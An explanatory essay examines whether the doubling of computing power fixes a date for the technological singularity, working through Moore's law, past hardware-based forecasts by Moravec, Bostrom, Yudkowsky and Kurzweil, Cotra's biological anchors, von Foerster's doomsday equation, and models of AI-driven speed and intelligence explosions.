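# Does the doubling of computing power fix a date for the singularity?

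## What do hardware doubling, singularity and intelligence explosion mean?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence transforms the world beyond what people can foresee. Some forecasters derive a date for it from the steady doubling of computing power. Their critics argue that steady doubling doesn't determine a date, and that progress will accelerate only once AI systems can do the research that human scientists and engineers do today.

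Part of the disagreement is about definitions. People use "computing power" for several quantities that grow at quite different rates, and "singularity" for events that could happen decades apart.

### What doubles

Moore's law, the best-known hardware doubling, concerns the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore proposed it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), when he ran the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

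Moore's 1975 paper *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* separated the growth in components per chip into its sources. The largest chips had about 20 times the area of the first transistor of 1959, and finer lines fit about 32 times as many components into the same space. Together these account for a factor of 640 in a total increase of about 65,000. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits and devices, which left less of the surface unused. Moore thought this last source was nearly exhausted and could add another factor of four at most, so he expected the doubling to slow to about once every two years by the end of the decade. The steady growth came from several engineering efforts combined, and it slowed when one of them ran short.

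Two years became the standard doubling period in Moore's law. Intel, which Moore co-founded, describes the law in *Moore's Law* as an observation about transistors per chip, not a law of nature, and adds that it became a target for the industry. Live Science's *What is Moore's Law* gives an average doubling time of 21 months over the following 40 years. The popular figure of 18 months was a separate claim about chip performance by David House, an Intel executive, according to the Alignment Forum's *Moore's Law*.

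Buyers of computing power care more about performance per dollar than about transistors. The best long series on this comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip that runs most AI. For AI chips sold since 2023, Epoch AI gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. Over this period, performance per dollar hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then grew at a rate of roughly one doubling a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Performance per chip can grow much faster than performance per dollar. In the same analysis, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100, a chip from 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times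 as much performance.

Total computing power grows faster than either, because buyers also spend more every year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion spent on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, doubling every seven or eight months. ("Compute" means the computing power available to train, run or experiment with AI systems.) The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The compute used to train the leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, because developers use more chips at once and train for longer.

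Anyone who extrapolates "the hardware trend" has to say which trend they mean. Suppose a milestone needs a thousand times more computing power than exists now, or about ten doublings. On the long-run trend in performance per dollar, reaching it would take 25 years. If the total stock of computing power kept growing as it did in 2025, it would take a little over six. The faster trend also depends on rising spending, without which the computing power bought each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar.

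None of these curves measures progress in software, meaning algorithms, training methods and data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this progress as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. But relaxing some statistical assumptions could change these estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and much of the gain may come from better data instead of new algorithms.

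Better hardware does not guarantee better software. Vernor Vinge (2005), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, raised the possibility in a talk that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then improve software by the same amount, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what computers can do. Vinge offered this as one way the singularity might fail to happen, though he did not think it the most likely outcome.

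### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time, so it gets very large but is still finite on every date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, called a finite-time singularity.

Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and double in the first two years. One keeps doubling every two years. The other takes one year for its next doubling, then half a year, then a quarter.

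| Size reached | Year, with a constant doubling time | Year, with a halving doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |
| Infinity | never | 4 |

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the mathematical models in 2010. One equation in Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* covers both columns:

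dX/dt = g·X^φ

Here X is the level of knowledge or technology, g is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how strongly the existing level helps to produce more. Growth is exponential if φ is 1, but if φ is above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date.

Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. With φ = 2, that factor is one half, as in the right-hand column. With φ = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, which looks almost steady, but infinitely many doublings still fit into about 30 years if the first takes two. With φ below 1, the doublings get longer and the quantity stays finite at every date.

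One historical example is the economist Michael Kremer's population model, which Sandberg summarises. In it, more people make more inventions, inventions build on earlier inventions, and better technology feeds more people. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so φ is 2 and the model gives an infinite population at a finite date. A finite-time singularity like this is a property of an equation, not a forecast that anything will actually become infinite. The real population left the hyperbolic path in the 1970s. Sandberg thinks such a model can still fit well for a long time, and that the infinity marks the point where something outside the model has to take over.

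### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a feedback loop in machine intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. His argument relies on machine design being an intellectual activity and assumes no rate of hardware improvement.

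In present usage, an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. AI systems that can build better ones won't necessarily do so at an accelerating rate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) compared the process to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium, which dies out if each neutron releases fewer than one new neutron on average. Likewise, if each improvement to an AI system leads on average to less than one further improvement of similar size, the process will die out, however clever the first machine was. Yudkowsky treats whether an explosion would happen as an unsettled quantitative question, whereas I. J. Good thought it followed almost from the definition.

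The loop can also run through different parts of the technology. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes improvements to software, chip designs and chip production. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone drives the acceleration while the stock of computers stays fixed. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first. The software loop also has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

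John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, used the word "singularity" in the 1950s to describe ever faster technological progress, in a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam later recalled. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge used the word mainly for the arrival of intelligence greater than human, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Foresight fails at that point because people cannot predict what minds well beyond their own will do, any more than other animals could have predicted what humans would do. A singularity in this sense does not require an infinity, as Vinge said outright in his 2005 talk.

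Vinge predicted that the singularity would occur between 2005 and 2030, basing those dates largely on the hardware trend. He warned in the same paper that developing the software would probably involve many false starts, so machines with minds might arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

### Three senses and their dates

Yudkowsky (2007) wrote a short essay to separate three meanings of "singularity" that were being confused. The first is accelerating change, in which advances in technology speed up further advances. Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can say roughly when technology will cross a given threshold. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate of this view. The second meaning is Vinge's limit on foresight, and the third is Good's intelligence explosion. Sandberg later counted nine meanings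 in the literature but found that these three were central.

The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the first smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. The forecaster assumes that people can predict a world run by minds greater than their own, which Vinge denied. The forecaster also assumes that much smarter chip designers would still improve chips at the old human pace, which contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion.

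The senses also imply different dates. An exponential curve has no special point, because it grows by the same factor in every period of equal length. A forecaster therefore has to choose a threshold to date accelerating change, as Kurzweil did for his date, which LessWrong gives as 2045. A limit on foresight would arrive with the first minds clearly smarter than humans, even if those minds were slow, expensive and few, and technology in general advanced at its usual pace. An intelligence explosion would begin when AI systems did enough of the research that each improvement sped up the next, which could conceivably happen before any single system was smarter than the best human researcher.

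Very fast growth could occur without greater-than-human minds. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run copies of scanned human brains as workers. The modeled economy doubles in months, though no agent in it is smarter than a person. Predicting the year of such an economy would date an enormous acceleration, but not the event that Good described. Yudkowsky has written that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

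### What "human-level" means

The critics' case depends on AI that can do research, so the relevant threshold is the human-level AI researcher, meaning an AI system that can do all the research work of a skilled human AI or chip researcher. That work includes picking problems worth working on, designing experiments, writing and debugging code, noticing when a result is wrong, and deciding what to try next. A system that does most of this superbly but needs a person for the rest is not yet at that level, although it may already speed the person up a good deal.

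This bar is in some ways lower than others in use. The system need not drive a car or raise a child. It also need not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, which would require surpassing every human at everything, because it only has to match one competent researcher. On British television in 1962, B. V. Bowden questioned the use of building a merely human-level machine when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that whoever could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. A simpler reply is that software can be copied. Sandberg concluded that extremely rapid growth would become likely once skilled minds could be copied, as AI systems can.

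The standard is higher than passing a conversation test like the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person. A system can chat convincingly for an hour and still be unable to complete a research project.

It is also a different kind of bar from matching the brain's raw processing power, the threshold that follows most naturally from hardware forecasts. A computer that matched the brain's processing power would still need software that could do the researcher's job. There is also no agreed figure for the brain's processing power. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop where one minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every two years, the gap between those two estimates amounts to about 46 years.

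## Does steady doubling point to a date?

An exponential curve has no special point because shifting it in time only rescales it. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every D years, it equals 2^(t/D) after t years. If we start counting s years later, the formula becomes 2^((t+s)/D) = 2^(s/D) × 2^(t/D), which is the original curve multiplied by a constant. Rescaling the vertical axis by that constant makes the two graphs identical. The "knee" where a chart of exponential growth seems to turn sharply upward depends on which years the chart covers. It appears in the late 1990s on a chart of 1980 to 2000, and in the late 2010s on a chart of the same curve from 2000 to 2020.

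The computer scientist Ed Felten used this to argue against the singularity in a series of blog posts around the start of 2018. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that he knew of no theoretical reason to expect a finite-time singularity in machine intelligence. Exponential growth alone doesn't imply an explosion either. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but its owner never suddenly becomes unimaginably rich. Computers improve much faster than savings grow, but Moore's law had already multiplied computing power about ten billion times over fifty years, and Felten argued in the second Princeton CITP post that society had changed only gradually in response.

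Felten's best example is computer chess. Chess programs gained rating points in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computers and algorithms both improved exponentially. That fits Vinge's worry that each doubling of hardware might add only the same amount of ability. But the line is straight partly because of the scale. Elo points, the standard measure of chess skill, track the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so a program that gains points steadily multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the measure chosen, and there's no agreed unit for intelligence.

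Once a forecaster has chosen a target, the date follows from a formula:

date = now + D × log2(target ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, and multiplying it by D gives the number of years. Suppose the best computers of 2026 fall short of some target by a factor of a million. Closing that gap takes about 20 doublings, so with a doubling time of two years they will reach the target in 2066. If the target should have been ten times higher, that adds only 3.3 doublings, or under seven years, and the date moves to about 2072. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) similarly noted in a footnote to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that raising the estimate of the brain's processing power tenfold would delay matching hardware by just three to five years.

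Steady doubling makes forecasts of the singularity look robust, because even a huge error in the target number of operations per second hardly moves the date. But that robustness only covers errors in the target's size. The formula gives a date when computers will reach any given number, including the number needed to simulate every termite on Earth. We would still need a reason to expect anything to happen when computers reach the target, and trying targets ten times larger or smaller doesn't provide one.

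### What the forecasters predicted

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec set the pattern that most later forecasters followed. He started from the retina, because researchers knew what it computes and had written vision programs that do similar work. Matching its detection of edges and motion took about a billion operations per second. He scaled this up by the number of neurons and estimated 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second for the whole brain.

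Moravec's date of 2010, often cited as his prediction for human-level AI, was for hardware. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. He allowed forty years, until about 2028, for machines that matched humans in reasoning, perception and action. The supercomputers came early. Moravec (2004) reported in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that several had passed the mark by the first years of the century. In 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, but none of these machines was available for robotics.

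The same 2004 note describes how Moravec's forecast changed over thirty years. In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations per second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the late 1990s he had raised the estimate to 10^14, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by neuron count, and the forecast date was about 2030.

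The hundredfold increase in the target would add only ten years of this delay, since Moravec's 1974 chart showed costs falling a hundredfold per decade. The rest comes from the budget. In the 1970s Moravec imagined a government spending billions on one machine, but by the 1990s he was waiting for an equally powerful computer that cost $1,000. That is a factor of a few million, or another thirty years at the same pace. Anyone who extends a hardware trend to a date has to assume a price for the computer, and changing that price moved Moravec's date about three times as far as changing the brain estimate did.

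Vinge gave a window without stating a target, and relied on Moravec. Most participants at the 1992 workshop Vinge described accepted Moravec's view that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain, which gives 2002 to 2032. Vinge's own window for greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030, falls just inside that range and has four years left.

Bostrom gave the most detailed calculation. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. As a low estimate of the brain's computing power, Bostrom used Moravec's figure of 10^14. For a high estimate, he multiplied the brain's 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, to get about 10^17. Supercomputers needed six doublings to reach the low estimate and sixteen to reach the high one. With a doubling time of 12 or 18 months, they would reach the first between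 2004 and 2008 and the second between 2015 and 2024.

Both hardware dates held up. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, and the Summit supercomputer passed 10^17 in 2018. Bostrom's forecast for software was less accurate. He had made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. In a 2005 postscript, he noted that computers had passed the lower target but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He had also warned in the original paper that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond fifteen years, but few of the people who borrowed his method repeated the warning.

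Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, used a hardware threshold as the first step of a longer argument. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted the passage that gives the date. In it, Yudkowsky combines then-current computing speeds, the then-current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and arrives at 2021 for the singularity. The date includes four years of ever faster doublings after machines reach human equivalence, so it implies human-equivalent AI in about 2017. Neither event happened by its predicted date. Yudkowsky later sharply criticized this kind of forecast.

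*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) includes the passage "Setting a Date for the Singularity" in its chapter on computing capacity, before the chapter on software. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of one human brain, 10^16 calculations per second, by about 2020, and 10^26 calculations per second by 2045. A year's production of computers would then have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He gave a separate date, 2029, for a machine passing the Turing test.

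Going from 10^16 to 10^26 takes 33 doublings. For all of them to happen between 2020 and 2045, performance per dollar would have to double every nine months. Epoch AI measured one doubling every 1.7 years for recent AI chips, and at that rate 33 doublings take 56 years. By Kurzweil's own method, then, the hardware behind the 2045 date would arrive decades late. Kurzweil nevertheless kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). AI may also reach human level without hardware that cheap.

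| Forecast | Target | Doubling time | Date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | about 18 months (implied) | supercomputer before 2010; human equivalence about 2028 | hardware early; 2028 still ahead |
| Vinge, 1993 | a brain's worth of hardware, no figure | not stated | 2005–2030 | window still open |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second | 12 or 18 months | hardware 2004–2008 and 2015–2024 | hardware on time; human-level AI did not come with it |
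| Yudkowsky, 2001 | the brain's raw processing power | two years in the illustration | 2021 | missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 | about nine months (implied) | 2029 and 2045 | both dates ahead; hardware well behind |

Forecasters who predicted supercomputers did well, but every date for AI that has already passed was wrong. The other dates have not failed yet, mostly because they are further off. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". In 2005, computers passed the 10^14 operations per second given in that chapter, but for years afterwards nobody knew how to make them intelligent.

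### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is the modern form of the method. Earlier forecasters asked how much computing power it takes to run a mind, but Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train one, because a neural network has to learn its abilities before anyone can use them. This training takes far more computation than running the trained network.

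Biology suggests several estimates of the computation needed to produce a mind. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 in its first thirty years, which is one estimate for educating a mind. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10^41 operations, which is an estimate for finding a mind by blind search. Cotra's other anchors lie mostly between the two and assume neural networks of roughly brain-like size that need different amounts of training. Cotra spreads probability over all of these estimates.

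Cotra also replaced the single hardware trend with three: computation gets cheaper, developers spend more on it, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. These rates add, so if the price of computation and the amount required both halve every two and a half years, the gap closes by a factor of four in that time, and the effective doubling time is fifteen months. Rising spending shortens it further. Cotra's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, was about 2050, with a wide spread on both sides.

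A tenfold error moves the date by only a few years, but Cotra's anchors range from 10^24 to 10^41, a gap of seventeen powers of ten, or 56 doublings. Even at fifteen months each, those doublings would take seventy years. The median therefore depends heavily on how much weight Cotra gave each anchor, which is a matter of judgement about how AI will be built.

Yudkowsky attacked the report in 2021 in an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec. He argued mainly that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how fast people learn to build AI, and how much computing power a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. Human-level AI arrives when the available computing power, which is rising, meets the required amount, which is falling, and nobody can find that date from the available computing power alone. So the hardware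 could arrive on schedule, as Moravec's did, without human-level AI following.

Yudkowsky argues that we can't work out from biology how much computing power human-level AI will need. In his view, brains and computers use resources so differently that basing the estimate on the brain is no better than predicting that the first human-level AI will run on 20 watts because the brain does.

Yudkowsky also tested how Cotra handled algorithms. If better algorithms only halve the computation needed every two or three years, then they made AI about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing power should therefore have been able to reproduce any result of 2021. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to find ways to train networks with several layers. Better algorithms reduced the computation needed for old tasks, but they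 also made new tasks possible, which a steady reduction in computation does not represent. I find it hard to see a good answer to this on the method's own terms.

Defenders of the method reply that Yudkowsky was unfair to Moravec, who had dated the supercomputer to 2010 and human equivalence to about 2028. Yudkowsky has Open Philanthropy make some of the other replies in his dialogue. Another reply is that the wide range in Open Philanthropy's report already expresses doubt about the anchors. A third is that critics who insist the true requirement must be lower than the biological estimate, because engineers will find routes that take less computation than evolution's did, are still using the estimate as a rough upper limit. Yudkowsky conceded that this last point had some weight.

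As of late 2026, Yudkowsky looks right that Cotra's forecast was too late. In 2022 Cotra moved the median from about 2050 to about 2040, and AI has since advanced faster than the original forecast would suggest. The lowest anchor was not accurate either, since training runs had passed 10^24 operations by 2022 without producing a system that could do a researcher's whole job. But Cotra looks right about the route. Progress came from large neural networks, trained by gradient descent (repeated small corrections to the network's settings) with rapidly growing amounts of compute. Yudkowsky had thought that a known route might suffice if human-level AI came as early as 2025, and expected an unfamiliar one if it took until 2040. He also gave "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a network at a time, as an example of a technique that could cut the computation needed, though he said he did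 not particularly expect it to matter. Many of the largest models now use it.

### How far compute drove progress

Moravec deserves credit for seeing that computing power mattered when many of his colleagues did not. In the early 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec found that the laboratory's mainframe could not run even simple stereo vision in real time.

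From the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, AI researchers worked on machines of about the same speed, because their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec describes how the typical research machine went from a $10 million supercomputer to a $10,000 workstation over that period, while its speed stayed at about a million instructions per second. Once that speed began to climb in the 1990s, robots started to drive long distances and programs to recognise speech. Moore's law had held throughout, but researchers felt its effects only when the computing power they could use began to grow.

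The pattern returned on a larger scale after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet, trained on two graphics processors, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The basic idea of such networks was decades old, but faster chips and a large collection of labelled images made it work. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had nearly the same design as its predecessor but over a hundred times as many adjustable parameters. Given a few examples, it could do tasks that the smaller model handled badly. A forecaster who in 2012 had predicted progress from computing power alone would have been more accurate than most experts.

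That bet still wouldn't have given a date. More compute improved AI throughout the period, but no particular amount of it marked the arrival of human-level ability.

The trend has also become harder to extend, because much of the growth now comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's figures, spending on AI chips rose by 63% between 2024 and 2025, while performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, or rises by about 50% a year. Together, these increases make the amount of computing power sold grow almost 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. This agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate from chip sales. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for roughly 55% of the growth, with a range of half to a little over 60% across plausible values for performance per dollar.

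Spending can't grow like this for long. Another ten years at 63% a year would take it from $196 billion to about $26 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's present annual output. The total installed stock depends on the same purchases, so anyone who uses that stock to date an event in the late 2030s is forecasting what investors as well as engineers will do.

### A curve that did contain a date

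Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the Princeton CITP post, saying that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. The world's population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%.

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues had fitted an equation to that history in 1960. Their paper in *Science* bore the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. With the constants that *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports, the equation is:

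population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

As the year approaches 2026.87, the divisor goes to zero and the population to infinity, so the formula gives a date without anyone having to supply a target. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 33 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, followed the curve further and found that the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

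The authors did not take the exact day, 13 November, seriously. The fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way, according to a report in *Science* reposted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), and the day was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster also did not expect the population to become infinite. In the paper's discussion, the authors foresaw social, biological or ecological limits that would hold it down, as Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*.

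The equation's estimates were close for three decades. It gives about 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion. For 2000 it gives 6.9 billion, against an actual population of about 6.1 billion, and for 2020 it gives more than 25 billion. The equation's date passed last month with a little over 8 billion people alive. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), puts the start of the shortfall at about 1993.

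The population growth rate had left the doomsday equation's curve much earlier. It peaked in the 1960s, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the departure to within a few years of the equation's publication. The total population took longer to leave the curve, because a population that has stopped accelerating still grows for decades. In 1990, the total still fit the equation well.

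Hyperbolic growth had depended on the loop between people and inventions that Kremer modelled. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, finds the same reasoning in the 1960 paper, namely that people, unlike bacteria, can think. Inventions continued, but they no longer led to proportionally more inventors. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) projects a peak in about 2030, around the time the old curve went to infinity.

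Computing power once looked as if it might be on such a curve too. According to the essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, computer power for a given price doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months during them and every year in the 1990s. If the doubling time had kept falling by six months a decade, it would have reached zero in about 2015, when the formula would have given infinite computing power. Instead, the doubling time lengthened, to 2.46 years in Epoch AI's long series for graphics processors. Engineers had better computers for designing each generation of chips, but their number and speed of thought did not double along with computing power.

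## What happens once the researchers run on the computers they improve?

Suppose AI systems take over the work of chip engineers and run on the chips they design. Each time the chips double in speed, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling comes sooner. Steady doubling then becomes hyperbolic growth, which mathematically reaches infinity on a specific date. But that date depends on when the AI systems take over, which we can't predict from the hardware trend.

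### Each doubling takes half as long

Say that human researchers double the speed of computers every D years. AI systems that have just matched them work at the same pace, so their first doubling also takes D years. They then run twice as fast and finish the next D years' worth of work in D/2 calendar years. The doubling after that takes D/4. The total is:

D + D/2 + D/4 + D/8 + ... = 2D

Each term is half of what remains to 2D, so the sum never passes 2D. If D is two years, this is the halving sequence tabulated earlier, which reaches infinity in year 4. The researchers don't notice any speedup, because each doubling still takes them two years of work. By the end of the tenth doubling, they have done 20 years of work in just under four years of outside time.

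Yudkowsky arrived at this series in 1996 by rewording Moore's law. He first said that computing speed doubles every two years, then "every two years of work", and finally "every two subjective years of work", meaning years as the researchers experience them (quoted in Hutter 2012, *Can Intelligence Explode?*). The three versions agree as long as the researchers are human. Once the researchers are programs, the last version gives doublings after two years, one more year, another six months and so on. Hutter points out that Moore's law, on this argument, implies its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect. In 2013 Yudkowsky gave a version with an 18-month doubling time, in which the doublings take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, and the series ends after 36 months.

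In both versions, the series begins when AI systems reach human equivalence. A four-year series would end in 2034 if they reach it in 2030, and in 2064 if they reach it in 2060. In Yudkowsky's old forecast of a singularity in 2021, only the last four years follow from this argument. The date for human equivalence came from comparing computers with brains.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) called this process a "speed explosion" to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion. He treats the two as logically independent, because minds could gain either speed or intelligence without the other. They would also work well together. Suppose two subjective years of work always produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level.

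Neither Chalmers nor Hutter expects computing speed to become literally infinite, since physics limits how fast a computer can run. But today's computers are very far from those limits, so a ceiling hardly changes the date. In the four-year series, computers are already a million times faster two minutes before the end. A more serious problem is that the twentieth doubling also takes only two minutes, and nobody can make a chip that quickly.

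### Buying more researchers

The argument is older than Yudkowsky's essay. Chalmers credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined buying more machine researchers instead of speeding up the existing ones. Someone spends a fixed sum each year on machines that can do a computer scientist's work. These machines help human researchers make computing cheaper, so the same sum buys more machines the next year.

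Solomonoff's model consists of two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

- c is the size of the computer science community, counting humans and machines, as a multiple of the human community. It starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, as a multiple of what it bought at the start. It also starts at 1.
- R is the rate of spending. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
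- A measures how fast a community of a given size makes computing cheaper. Solomonoff assumed that humans alone halve the price every four years, which makes A equal to ln 2 ÷ 4, or about 0.173.

In the first equation, machines join the research community as fast as the money buys them. In the second, the percentage rate of improvement is proportional to the number of researchers. Once the machines match the human community, the number of researchers has doubled (c = 2), so the halving time falls from four years to two.

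To combine the equations, we rewrite the second as dx/dt = A·c·x and divide it by the first. This gives dx/dc = A·c/R, so x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R. Putting that value of x back into the first equation leaves:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the community grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, like the human population in Kremer's model. It therefore becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

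| Spending rate R | Solomonoff's infinity point | By direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.4 years |
| 0 | never | never |

If R is zero, nobody buys machine researchers. The research community stays at its human size, and computing power per dollar grows exponentially, doubling every four years forever. The infinity point appears only when machines join the research.

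Any spending above zero eventually produces an infinity point, and a smaller budget only delays it. With R at 0.001, it comes after about 34 years. For very small budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time human researchers take to make the machines ten times cheaper.

Solomonoff also guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, the number he assumed would match the whole computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halves every four years, it falls about a thousandfold in forty years, bringing the total to $100 million in 2025. In Solomonoff's calculation, spending $10 million a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1, so the infinity point comes about 11 years later, in 2036.

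He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that point, but he thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. In the equations, the community passes 100 times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity point, so the two events give nearly the same date.

The 2025 start date marks when hardware would become cheap. The model also needs software that can do a computer scientist's work, which Solomonoff saw as the main bottleneck. That software required a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take from 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25. A machine with human-level ability in science might follow about a decade after the theory. Money was no obstacle in 2025, when buyers spent thousands of times Solomonoff's budget on AI chips, even after adjusting for inflation. But no machine could do all of a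 computer scientist's work, so his model's starting condition was still unmet.

Solomonoff reconsidered the numbers after the paper was final. He thought he might have underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, which would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. But he might have overestimated the hardware needed to match the whole community by at least as much. Human scientists share ideas through speech and writing, which carry very little of what each of them knows. The parts of one large machine could share everything, so a machine twice as large might do much more than twice the research.

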